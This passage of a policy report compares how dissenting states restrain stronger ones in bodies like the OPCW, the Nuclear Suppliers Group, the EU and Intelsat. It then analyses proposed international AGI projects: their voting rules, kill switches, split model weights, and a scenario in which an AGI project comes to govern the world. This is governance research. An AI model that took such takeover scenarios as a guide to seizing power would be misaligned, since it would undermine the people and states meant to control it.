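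A majority in The Hague could not replace everything the Security Council had provided. The Council's 2015 resolution had obliged Syria to give investigators access to places, people and material, and the OPCW has no comparable power over its members. No member of the team entered Syria until February 2025, two months after rebels overthrew Assad, according to the OPCW's March report (OPCW, 2026). The team's fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the first to benefit from Syrian cooperation, dealt with a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, more than nine years earlier.

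In May 2026 the OPCW said that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in Syria, according to Space War's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria had been required to declare all its chemical weapons since it joined the OPCW in 2013. Investigators working from abroad could use witnesses, samples and satellite images to show who had dropped a particular cylinder, but they could find hidden stocks only once a government let them in.

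### Expiry dates and substitute bodies

The Syria investigation got a better replacement than the North Korea panel did, largely because another treaty organisation already dealt with the subject and could decide by majority. No such organisation monitors sanctions on North Korea. Governments could have asked for a new panel from the General Assembly, which had set up a body in 2016 to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. The monitors would then have had a UN mandate, though not the power to compel anyone. Campaigning for the votes would have taken longer than starting with the eleven governments that already agreed.

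Even the OPCW's solution is narrow. In December 2025, the organisation stated that the 2018 mandate to set up an investigation team covers only Syria and that members would have to decide again for any other country (OPCW, 2025). A power to name perpetrators anywhere had been "out of the question" in 2018. The secretariat can help a state that asks for assistance with an attack on its own territory, but this is little use when its government is the suspect.

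Expiry dates make it easier to create a body and let members close one that does poor work. Russia voted for both investigations, but it might well have vetoed them if their mandates had been permanent. A mandate that continued unless a majority voted to end it would have protected the investigators, but a state with a veto has little reason to agree to such a mandate if it or an ally might later be investigated.

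Existing AI bodies differ in how easily a single state could end their work. The autonomous weapons group in Geneva has two years, after which any party to the weapons convention can block an extension. The Council of Europe's AI convention provides for a permanent Conference of the Parties, which will not need renewal but will have no inspectors. The General Assembly must appoint new members to the UN's scientific panel on AI when the current terms end in 2029, and no single state can block those appointments.

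A body can also weaken without losing its mandate if members fail to fill its posts. The Security Council's sanctions committee on North Korea survived the 2024 veto because it had no expiry date. But members did not agree on a chair for 2025 until that May, and the post was vacant again when Security Council Report prepared its *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

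## When dissenting members hold out: the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the EU

A small state can also use a veto to protect a rule that stronger members want to relax, and some proposals for an international AGI project expect certain members to do this. In 2008 six governments tried it in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), where any one of them could have stopped the United States, but all six gave way.

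### The American request

The NSG's members agree on conditions for exporting nuclear material and technology. Supplier countries formed the group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and it had 45 members in 2008. It decides by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Under the main condition, members sell reactors and fuel only to countries that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear facilities. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) are exempt. India has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, so it could not meet the condition without opening its weapons programme to inspectors.

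President George W. Bush wanted an exemption for India. He had agreed with its government in July 2005 to resume civil nuclear trade, and India had promised to open its civilian reactors to inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement on 1 August 2008. WikiLeaks' *Cable 08UNVIEVIENNA437*, a report by American diplomats in Vienna, records that Switzerland was by far the harshest critic there. The Swiss warned that the agreement and an NSG exemption would together end the non-proliferation regime "as we know it".

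In theory, the objectors had a strong position. The American deal with India could not take effect without the exemption, as the New Zealand government noted in a statement reprinted in Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008). If members failed to agree, the ban would continue, and Bush had less than five months left in office.

### The August and September meetings

When the group met on 21 and 22 August, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland made a joint opening statement. The Indian journalist Siddharth Varadarajan obtained it and printed it in full (Varadarajan (2008), in *NSG statement by the ‘Gang of Six’*). According to WILPF, almost half the group's members proposed some 50 amendments to the American draft.

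The six wanted nuclear trade to end if India tested again. They also wanted to bar sales of technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, which can produce material for bombs as well as reactors. India insisted on a "clean" exemption without such terms, the Arms Control Association reported, and the meeting ended without a decision.

Concern for the NPT may not have been the only motive. An American cable described in Down To Earth's *Another leak* links New Zealand's stance partly to its disarmament minister, Phil Goff, who was frustrated with India's refusal to compromise in world trade talks. This does not make New Zealand's objection insincere, but a member that objects on principle can have other interests too.

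Before the next meeting, the American ambassador to India, David Mulford, spoke to envoys of the six members that had objected to the deal. He told them that the August meeting had shocked Washington and that India felt betrayed, according to diplomats quoted by Dawn.

The group met again on 4 September. The next day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly restated his country's commitments, including the test moratorium. The six welcomed this but still wanted the exemption to depend on it. Varadarajan (2008) reported that Russia and France joined India in rejecting an automatic end to trade because they did not want a committee to force such a decision on them. Norway, the Netherlands and others then suggested that the text refer to Mukherjee's statement.

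An Indian official told Varadarajan that small committees drafted the wording and American delegates passed it to Indian officials, who accepted, changed or rejected it. The official said India had approved a final draft shortly before 11:30 that night. Although India was not a member, it probably had more influence over the text than most members did.

Mainstream Weekly reports the order in which the remaining holdouts dropped their objections. The table's last column adds whether a treaty committed the United States to defend each one.

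| Government | Gave way | US defence commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 5 September | Yes, through NATO |
| Norway | 5 September | Yes, through NATO |
| Switzerland | By 1:00 on 6 September | No |
| Japan | Later on 6 September | Yes |
| China | After Japan | No |
| Austria, Ireland, New Zealand | Last | No (suspended for New Zealand in 1986) |

Pacific Forum (2019) reports that New Zealand gave way earlier, leaving only Austria and Ireland holding out. The accounts agree that the group adopted the exemption on 6 September, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Public statement* (2008) confirms that it did so by consensus.

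### What the objectors obtained

Paragraph 3 of the decision makes India's 2005 pledges and Mukherjee's statement the "basis" of the exemption. Austria could therefore say that it had secured a formal pledge from India to keep its moratorium on nuclear testing, as China Daily's *Nuclear supplier countries approve US-India deal* (2008) reported. But members did not oblige themselves to stop selling to India if it tested.

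Nine governments, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, added national statements on how they understood the decision. Japan said that members had granted the exemption on condition that India kept its commitments. Such statements may help a government justify stopping its own exports, but they don't bind a competitor that wants to continue. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on weapons policy, warned that Indian officials thought they had legal commitments that would soften the consequences of another nuclear test, while NSG members thought they could still isolate India if it held one.

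The six objectors made progress on their demand to restrict enrichment and reprocessing sales only after the United States, which had opposed them, took it up. In February 2009 India's foreign secretary protested that an American proposal to restrict these sales through the NSG would depart from the two countries' agreement. India's protests had little effect, according to The Hindu's *NSG all set to up-end India's clean waiver*.

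### Why they gave way

Sharon Squassoni of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in *Missed Opportunity* (2008) that the group had succumbed to "enormous pressure" from Bush and his administration. The order in which members gave way fits this explanation fairly well, because the two NATO members among the six, Norway and the Netherlands, moved first, and Japan, another American ally, moved before China. However, Norway and the Netherlands had also helped propose the compromise, so they may simply have been satisfied with it. No public record shows that the United States threatened any of the six with a specific penalty.

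The objectors had also asked for changes to the draft, so other members could satisfy them by rewording it. New Zealand's statement afterwards described what it and like-minded countries had wanted while "allowing the exemption to proceed". A government that accepts the aim and bargains over terms will find it hard to refuse once it has won some of them, even if it hasn't won the important ones.

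Finally, the last three countries lost China's backing. China had reportedly encouraged Austria and Ireland to hold out, while telling other delegations only that it needed time for instructions from Beijing. Bush then reportedly spoke to China's president, Hu Jintao, and the Chinese delegation stayed away on the final day. Without China, the three small countries would have had to take the blame for the failure alone.

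### China's refusal to admit India

India applied to join the group itself in May 2016. The United States, Russia, France and Britain supported it, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi lobbied other leaders in person, including China's president, Xi Jinping. At the annual meeting in Seoul that June, China refused to admit India on the ground that it had not signed the NPT.

China's negotiator, Wang Qun, said this requirement was made "not by China, but by the group as a whole", according to The Wire's *India Stumbles at NSG Door, Blames One Country for Tripping It Up*. He overstated how firm it was, since France had belonged to the group for years before it joined the NPT in 1992. The Hindu reported that China even denied opposing India, saying members had discussed only the general question of countries outside the NPT.

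China opposed India's entry again in 2017, according to Firstpost's *Wuhan spirit fails to break NSG deadlock*. Dawn's *China against India-specific NSG waiver* reported that in 2019 China said it would discuss India only after members had agreed on a plan for all countries outside the NPT, and that it gave no timetable.

China probably had more at stake in 2016 than in 2008, when it gave way before Austria did. Its size alone doesn't explain the different outcome, because it was already a great power in 2008. The 2008 exemption let India buy reactors, but membership would have given India a vote under the consensus rule. India could then have blocked Pakistan, a close partner of China that applied just after India did.

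China's condition was also much harder to meet by adding a paragraph. The NPT recognises only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, so India could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. Diplomatic sources told the news agency IANS that seven other members upheld China's objection, including Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway (Business Standard's *India's NSG dream hits the Great Wall of China*). Because China led the opposition, these governments could defend the treaty with much less risk to their relations with Washington.

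### Article 7 and the promise of mutual protection

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the EU discipline a member government that violates the Union's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. The European Parliament, the Commission or a third of the member states can start the procedure. Four fifths of the governments in the Council, where national ministers meet, can then declare a clear risk of a serious breach. This declaration carries no penalty. To go further, national leaders must agree unanimously that there is a serious and persistent breach. Ministers can then decide, by a qualified majority, to suspend some of the member state's rights, such as voting. The accused government has no vote at any of these stages.

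The Commission started the procedure against Poland in 2017, after the country's ruling party had brought the courts under political influence. The Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018, accusing the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, of weakening the courts and the free press. Under the treaty, a government could not veto sanctions against itself, but it could veto sanctions against another member. Orbán had already said in 2016 that Hungary would never support sanctions against Poland, and in 2018 the Polish government promised to vote against sanctions on Hungary.

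This promise only partly explains why the Council never voted on whether there was a clear risk of a serious breach. With 27 member states, 21 of the other 26 governments are enough to declare such a risk, so Hungary and Poland could not have blocked that step by themselves. By November 2025 the Council had held nine hearings on Hungary, according to XpatLoop's *EC Still Shares Concerns that Triggered Article 7 Procedure Against Hungary* (2025). That month the Parliament voted 415 to 193 for a resolution criticising the lack of decisive action (European Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*).

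In *Brussels poised to step up action on Hungary* (2012), Hugo Brady of the Centre for European Reform said governments would be reluctant to use Article 7 because they might later become its targets. They also had little reason to offend Hungary with a declaration when they knew the sanctions would fail.

### Withholding money by qualified majority

In 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that lets it withhold funds when breaches of the rule of law put its budget at risk. The Commission proposes withholding the funds, and the Council approves it by a qualified majority, usually at least 15 of the 27 states with 65% of the EU's population, so one ally of the targeted government cannot block it. Hungary and Poland saw that they could lose funds and blocked the EU's long-term budget, which requires unanimity. They lifted their veto after other leaders agreed that the Commission would wait for a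 court ruling before using the regulation. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the regulation in February 2022, so the veto only delayed its use.

In December 2022 the Council suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary over problems with public contracts, prosecutions and conflicts of interest. The EU held back further money under other rules, and by November 2025 the total was about €18 billion, of which Hungary had permanently lost €1 billion.

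Orbán made some changes, but the Commission found that a law Hungary submitted in December 2024 was insufficient, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*. He could also retaliate wherever the EU still needed unanimity. The European Parliament complained that Hungary had vetoed decisions on Ukraine and Russia to extract concessions on the rule of law. Majority voting on one decision protects the majority less if a dissenter can retaliate by vetoing others.

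Voters removed Orbán on 12 April 2026, after 16 years in power. His successor, Péter Magyar, reached a deal with the Commission in May and changed the laws on public contracts and conflicts of interest. On 13 October the Council ended the 2022 measures and released €4.2 billion (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). About €2 billion more was still blocked in September over asylum, academic freedom and a child protection law (Antena 3, *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*).

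Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian member of the European Parliament, argues that Orbán's system collapsed because the EU money stopped. Magyar had campaigned on getting the funds back, so the suspension probably helped him. But Orbán stayed in office for more than three years after the suspension began, and after 16 years voters had many other reasons to want a change.

Hungary's Article 7 case continued after the government that caused it had left office. The EU closed Poland's case in 2024, after Donald Tusk's coalition replaced the previous government. The European Parliament debated Hungary's case on 24 November 2026 and expected to vote in December, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac, no u Bruxellesu nema suglasnosti*. Ending the case requires two thirds of the votes, and the Socialists, liberals and Greens thought it was too early to end it.

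The EU's rule-of-law conditions on funding may weaken too. Il Foglio's *Funds released to Hungary* (2026) reported that Italy wants to remove them from the 2028 to 2034 budget. Governments adopt that budget unanimously, so Italy has the same kind of leverage that Hungary and Poland used in 2020.

### When dissent restrains

The same resources help a government hold out whatever its motive, so it is reasonable to infer from these cases what a member trying to restrain a coalition would need. But two cases cannot establish a general rule, and Hungary and Poland were resisting restraint rather than trying to impose it.

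An objector needs some independence from the leading member. One that relies on that member for defence, money or technology may give way before anyone threatens it. Independence is not enough, as China's retreat in 2008 shows, and a dependent member can still hold out, as Orbán did despite losing EU funds.

Allies matter most if they commit in advance. The six NSG objectors made a joint statement, but the Netherlands and Norway could still settle before the others. Hungary and Poland's promise to protect each other was stronger because each government expected to need it. Countries defending a principle seldom have such a direct interest in protecting each other, so they would have to create one, for example by agreeing to accept a compromise only together.

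Dissenting and leading members can both lose by leaving. If Austria had left the NSG in protest, it would have lost its vote and made the exemption easier to pass. As in WAICO, a threat to leave works only if the other members would be worse off without the one making it. The leading member must also lack what Gruber calls go-it-alone power. The United States lacked it in 2008 because its deal with India needed the group's consent.

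Dissenting members find it harder to back down once they have stated their position publicly. The NSG negotiated in private, so its members could accept weak wording and call it a success before outsiders had read it. If the six had publicly promised to reject any exemption without an automatic end to trade, they would have found the final text harder to defend at home. But the leading member also learns from a public refusal whom to press, and a small country will find that pressure easier to bear while others are also refusing.

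## Intelsat and the proposals for an international AGI project

Some researchers want several governments to build AGI together, with the smaller partners restraining the United States. Their main model is Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. The United States began with 61% of the votes and a veto over every decision, but it lost the veto when a new agreement took effect in 1973. The case shows how a leading state can write its advantage into the rules of a standing body, and how that advantage can later shrink.

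### Why the United States wanted partners

The United States could have built the system alone, so it had what Gruber calls go-it-alone power. Comsat, a private company that Congress created in 1962 to set up the system, raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share sale. It ordered the first satellite before the other governments had signed anything, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

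The United States wanted partners in Intelsat mainly for political reasons. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and a communications system that served poor countries would be a propaganda victory for Washington. Imposing the system on other countries would have undermined that victory. American officials also feared that AT&T, the dominant telephone company, would otherwise build a network for rich countries only. In any case, the United States needed other governments to set aside radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory.

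European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They decided to negotiate as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. It kept the UN and developing countries out of the first talks, partly because they would probably have asked for one vote per country.

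### The votes under the interim agreement

Each Intelsat member's share of the votes equalled its share of the costs, which depended on how much international telephone traffic it was likely to send by satellite. Calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico also counted, which raised the American share.

The treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 19 founding participants. The United States had 61.0% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, probably a slip.) Each share would shrink as new members joined, but the newcomers together could never have more than 17%. If they took all 17%, the United States would keep 83% of its original share, or 50.6% of the votes.

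Intelsat's governing committee took ordinary decisions by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could win them alone. But a meeting was valid only if other members with at least 8.5 percentage points of the vote also attended.

Fourteen kinds of major decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, needed more support. For these, the United States had to find another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so even with all three on its side it needed 4 more from Europe. The European members had 30.5 points and could block a major decision if they voted together, but Britain, France or West Germany could each break that veto by supplying those 4 points alone.

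For some of these decisions, the veto also expired after 60 days. If members had not agreed by then on a budget item, contract or launch for the first phases of the system, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, which Canada, Australia and Japan together could just meet. If those three sided with Washington, Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously. This is weak evidence that its members agreed, because members who know they will lose a vote have little reason to force one.

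### The manager and the launchers

Comsat cast the American vote and also managed the system, proposing projects, running the bidding and signing contracts. By 1972 the United States supplied about 52% of Intelsat's capital but received 92% of its spending. The interim agreement provided for spreading contracts among the members only where bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. American firms were years ahead, so they would have won most contracts under a neutral manager too. Still, other members complained that Comsat preferred its own research to outside contracts, and the outside share rose only after they pressed for it.

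Early control also let the United States choose geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth, over the lower-orbit satellites that AT&T had been working on. This choice suited the American military. It also helped poor countries, because the ground stations were simpler and cheaper.

The agreement's preamble committed members to a "single" global system. None of its articles explicitly forbade a rival, although Forethought's history describes regional systems as disallowed. The United States had a stronger means of preventing one, because Western countries depended on American rockets to reach geostationary orbit. In September 1965 President Johnson approved *NSAM 338*, a directive that supported a single global system and allowed the United States to withhold its space technology from other countries. Governments that wanted American help with satellites had to promise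 in writing to follow Intelsat's rules.

### Europe's response

France and West Germany decided to build their own satellite, Symphonie. A primary motive was to improve Europe's long-run position against the United States in aerospace, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*. The project also tested whether the United States would launch a competitor. The United States launched the two Symphonie satellites in 1974 and 1975, but only on condition that they remain experimental and carry no commercial traffic.

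This dependence helped persuade European governments to fund their own rocket, Ariane, which they approved in July 1973. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* reports that Hubert Curien, who headed the French space agency, later said Symphonie had contributed to that decision. By the 1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market.

Europe also began a joint satellite programme in December 1971, which its planners had expected to cost the equivalent of about $450 million. *ESRO's Telecommunications Programme and the OTS Project (1970-1974)* (Russo, 1994) recounts that the postal and telephone administrations that were supposed to use it doubted it would pay, because their studies found the ground network cheaper. Governments went ahead with this substitute largely because they wanted their own industry to be able to compete, and building it took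 them well over a decade.

### What loosened American control

In 1964 the European governments accepted poor terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. The interim agreement required proposals for a permanent arrangement by January 1969 and aimed to have one in force by January 1970. But the interim agreement would continue until a replacement took effect, so the United States lost nothing by delay. The replacement came into force in February 1973, three years late.

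The new agreement, INTELSAT (1971), capped any member's vote on the governing board at 40%, however much it used the system. Important decisions needed the approval of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could block the first route alone, since the others had only 60%, but to block the second it needed three other governors to vote with it. A member with a large share could still strongly influence decisions, but no longer had a veto.

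Comsat also had to give up managing the system within six years. Members that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat about technical compatibility and economic harm, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. The agreement did not apply at all to satellites used solely for national security.

The promise to renegotiate gave the other members a date and a forum, and by that date they also had more bargaining power. Other countries were using the system more, which reduced the American share of the votes, and Europe was becoming a plausible competitor. Both sides had expected this in 1964. The United States wanted control mainly over the early choices and knew it would have to make concessions later in return.

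Intelsat entrenched American control for about eight and a half years and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite traffic for somewhat longer. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. Regional satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables then took much of the business, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed applying the Intelsat model to AI, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He presents the proposal as unfinished, expects many details to be wrong, and only tentatively favours any such project. His definition of AGI includes doing people's work more cheaply than they can.

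His project would have nine founders. Five are the members of Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose companies are essential to making chips. Other governments could buy equity and join later. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, though Taiwan's government has perhaps the most leverage over the chip supply.

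The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs several times larger than they could otherwise afford. Members would agree to stop frontier training outside it. Non-members that refrained from frontier training would get a share of the equity, restricted access to the models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would end all AI-related trade with countries that did not refrain.

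MacAskill includes several precautions against an American takeover. Half the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The arrangement would be interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

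The table compares the voting rules with Intelsat's.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1971 | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 61% at first | At most 40% | 52% |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority of votes cast | No separate rule for minor questions of substance | Majority of votes |
| Major decisions | US share plus 12.5 points | Two thirds of votes and four governors, or all governors but three | Two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders |
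| Can the United States block alone? | Yes | No | Yes |

MacAskill says the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI by creating a monopoly". He accepts this because he thinks the most likely alternative is American control with no foreign partners. The partners would bring money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets or start a rival project. He concedes that such threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close.

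### Working the votes

With 52% of the equity, the United States could win every ordinary decision alone. It could also block any major decision alone, because the others would have at most 48%. To pass a major decision, it would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could block it. Those eight have only 15% of the equity between them, and four of average size would have 7.5%, so this requirement gives them far more power than their equity would.

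The requirement for two thirds of the votes is less reliable, because it depends on who buys the remaining equity. MacAskill reserves 10% for countries in good standing and offers 23% to later investors, including companies, which would receive profits but no votes. The results below are not in the proposal but follow from its percentages by simple arithmetic.

| Equity that counts in a vote | Total | US share | Two thirds alone? |
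|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| All except the reserved 10% | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All except 23% bought by companies | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

If companies bought the whole 23% and that equity carried no votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. Its share would fall below two thirds only if more than 78 points of equity carried votes. If the reserved 10% voted, as the total of 77 assumes, governments would have to buy more than one point of the 23 for that to happen. If none of the reserved equity voted, they would have to buy more than 11. Outsiders that receive reserved equity probably cannot vote with it, because the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership.

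The problem would be worst at the start, when the founders would be choosing a developer and settling the AI's basic principles. The project would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs, so on the first day the United States might have between 67.5% and 77.6% of the votes that counted.

The members could instead count company shares in the total without letting anyone vote them. The United States would then have 52 of 100 points and need support from other members. Passing anything would also be harder, because the companies' 23 points would have the same effect as permanent votes against.

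Requiring the support of two thirds of the founders protects the allies however members count the equity. But the draft treaty leaves out this test and requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions. If companies bought the 23%, the United States could decide alone which company develops AGI, when to release a model, which countries are in good standing and how to enforce the rules. It could also amend the treaty to remove any remaining protection. The appendix is meant to spell out the main proposal, so the omission may well be an oversight, but governments would sign only the treaty.

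The treaty also leaves out the kill switches and the divided weights, and it replaces the ban on outside frontier training with an approval rule. A member could train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations if the project approved and could verify that the model could not do much AI research itself. The project could change this compute limit as methods improved.

### What counts as a major decision

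The treaty's list of major decisions doesn't include the training limit or the approval of outside training runs, so these would be ordinary decisions unless members treated them as part of enforcement. As ordinary decisions, the United States could approve a run by an American company and refuse one by a British company, or lower the limit for everyone, without any other member's vote.

The budget is not on the list either, though it was a major decision at Intelsat in 1964. Whoever controls the budget can decide how to divide spending between safety tests and larger models. The treaty also has no quorum requirement, so the other members could not stop a meeting by staying away, as they could have at Intelsat.

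Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Members could add the training limit, the budget and the appointment of senior staff to the list. They could also count only equity that governments hold and cap any one government's votes below two thirds. The United States might then find the project less attractive. MacAskill gave the US a majority because he thought it would otherwise refuse to join.

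The list includes limits on the AI's basic principles. Under the treaty, these limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. This addresses the danger of secret loyalties more directly than a voting rule does, provided the other members can check what the developer has built.

### The argument that the project could become a world government

The stakes of these voting rules depend on how powerful the project becomes. A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), argues that the first project to build AGI might end up governing the world without anyone having planned it. The argument runs as follows:

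1. Someone has to decide what principles the AGI follows, and what happens when they are unclear. By default that would be the project's governing board.
2. AGI might improve AI research so much that it soon led to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. How fast this would go is unknown.
3. If it went fast enough, and others could not catch up, the project could overpower every other state. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army or stop others from developing AI of their own.
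4. The board could still choose to share this power, but nobody could make it do so.

The note treats this as one possibility to plan for, along with slow progress and competitors catching up. It argues that a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could seize it first. Other countries could restrain a single government by threatening war or cutting off its supply of chips.

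Outside threats would work less well against a coalition than against a single country. A coalition would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would have fewer potential enemies. The case for a multilateral project therefore depends on its members restraining each other.

### Are coalitions less likely to turn authoritarian?

MacAskill gives two reasons to expect members to do this. Each country would fear that the others might disempower it, so it would demand checks before joining. He also thinks few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. A coalition that decides by majority follows its median leader, who is much less likely to want to become a dictator than a leader picked at random.

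A hypothetical example shows how strong the second argument could be. If nine countries have one vote each, and each independently has a 10% chance of being led by someone who wants a dictatorship, the chance that at least five of the leaders want one is about 1 in 1,100, compared with 1 in 10 for a single country.

But this doesn't hold for ordinary decisions in MacAskill's own project. When one country has 52% of the votes, it is the median, and the chance goes back to 1 in 10. The argument applies to major decisions if the founders' test is in force. The United States and five others would then all need such leaders, and on the same assumptions the chance of that is about 1 in 23,000. So how much a coalition protects against dictatorship depends heavily on which decisions count as major.

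The assumption that leaders are independent is also too favourable, because the same economic shock or political movement can bring similar leaders to power in several countries at once. And an ambitious leader may not need partners who share the ambition, only partners who are unwilling to oppose their main ally, as the smaller members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group eventually were in 2008.

The first reason, mutual fear, seems stronger because even a prime minister who cares only about national power has a reason to stop another country from taking control of the project. But the allies would have the most leverage before the project succeeded, while the United States still needed their equipment and researchers. Intelsat's smaller members gained bargaining power over time, but the partners in an AGI project might lose it, for example once the United States had enough chips or the AI could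 do the work of foreign specialists. Forethought's history of Intelsat acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to give up influence later if its dominance were growing. The kill switches and divided weights are meant to preserve some of the allies' leverage once the United States no longer needs their help.

Changes within member countries are another difficulty. The note on world government proposes fixing each country's votes during the interim arrangement, which members would renegotiate after a set number of years. Otherwise, a country might gain control by increasing its population, for example with digital citizens. But a country whose democracy collapsed would also keep its votes until the renegotiation. The draft treaty doesn't provide for expelling such a member, whereas Intelsat's 1971 agreement let members remove one that broke its obligations.

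### Who would be left out

The nine founding countries have roughly a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill concedes that this is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any international control.

According to the companion note, a wider membership would add less than it seems, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This may be a reasonable way to think about the variety of moral views a government would consider, but it is a poor measure of fairness. Billions of people would still be excluded, however small the ratio, and those who already had a say would be unlikely to speak for them where their interests conflicted.

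The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%. This lends some support to keeping the founding group democratic. But people who like a strong leader at home might not want a foreign one to run the world, and governments, rather than the public, would cast the votes.

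Outside states that expected the project to rule them might also try to steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the data centres. Forethought therefore wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible promises. But once the project had superintelligence, outsiders would struggle to enforce its promises because they would have little left to threaten it with.

MacAskill also worries that the project itself would be an unusual form of government, might be slow and bureaucratic, and would concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. If several companies in different countries stayed close in capability, they could limit each other without a treaty. An international project would end that competition to gain time for safety.

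### A project without the United States

A blueprint for multinational AI development from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative instead proposes that mid-sized powers pool money, computing capacity and researchers to develop their own advanced AI, so that they would not have to rely on American or Chinese systems.

No member of such a group would naturally have a majority, so the members could restrain each other more easily than in MacAskill's project. They would have less influence over the leaders, the United States and China, which would remain outside. The project would also need chips designed by American companies, and the US government could block their sale, much as it once set conditions for launching European satellites.

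A rival allied project could still help its members bargain. MacAskill lists one, an "Airbus for AGI", among the threats that might persuade the United States to accept partners. Europe had no such threat when it negotiated over Intelsat in 1964, and it got much better terms once it was building satellites. But a rival project could also speed up the race, and Europe and its partners may have fewer years to catch up in AI than they had in satellites.

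### Separating the builder from the inspector

Haydn Belfield, a British researcher, proposes four institutions instead of one. National regulators would assess and approve the largest training runs. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would check that each country's regulation met a common standard. An agreement on chips would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. A partnership between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models.

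In MacAskill's plan, the project that builds AGI also decides who else may train large models. Belfield gives these jobs to different bodies, so a majority in the development project would not automatically control inspections. This advantage depends on who governs the inspection agency. If the same few governments ran both bodies, they could certify themselves and use the chip agreement to shut out competitors. A country that relied on imported chips would also find it hard to challenge a decision to withhold certification.

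### Shares instead of seats

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a much smaller change in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Private companies would keep developing AGI under government rules, but would sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments. People in many countries would share in the profits and have some influence as owners.

This plan requires no new treaty organisation and relies on company law and property rights that investors already understand, so it could start sooner than the other plans. It also gives shareholders a formal role that MacAskill reserves for governments. But influence would go to those with money to invest, and many poor countries have little.

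The host country would remain the strongest party. It could tax the company, restrict what it sold abroad or take it over, even if the foreign shareholders objected. They might receive compensation, but if AGI made the host overwhelmingly powerful, no foreign court could make it pay. Bostrom's plan relies on the host continuing to respect property rights. MacAskill's kill switches and divided weights are meant to protect the partners if it does not.

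### A ban with vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence an extreme danger, has drafted an agreement to prevent anyone from building it prematurely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, ban certain research, and track AI chips to check that members complied. Members of the coalition's Executive Council would have vetoes.

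A veto has a different effect here than in the Geneva weapons talks, because the prohibition would already be in force. One government could keep the others from relaxing it, even if all of them wanted to resume development. Neither China nor the United States would have a reason to sign if the other and its allies could outvote it later, so a ban that includes both may require vetoes.

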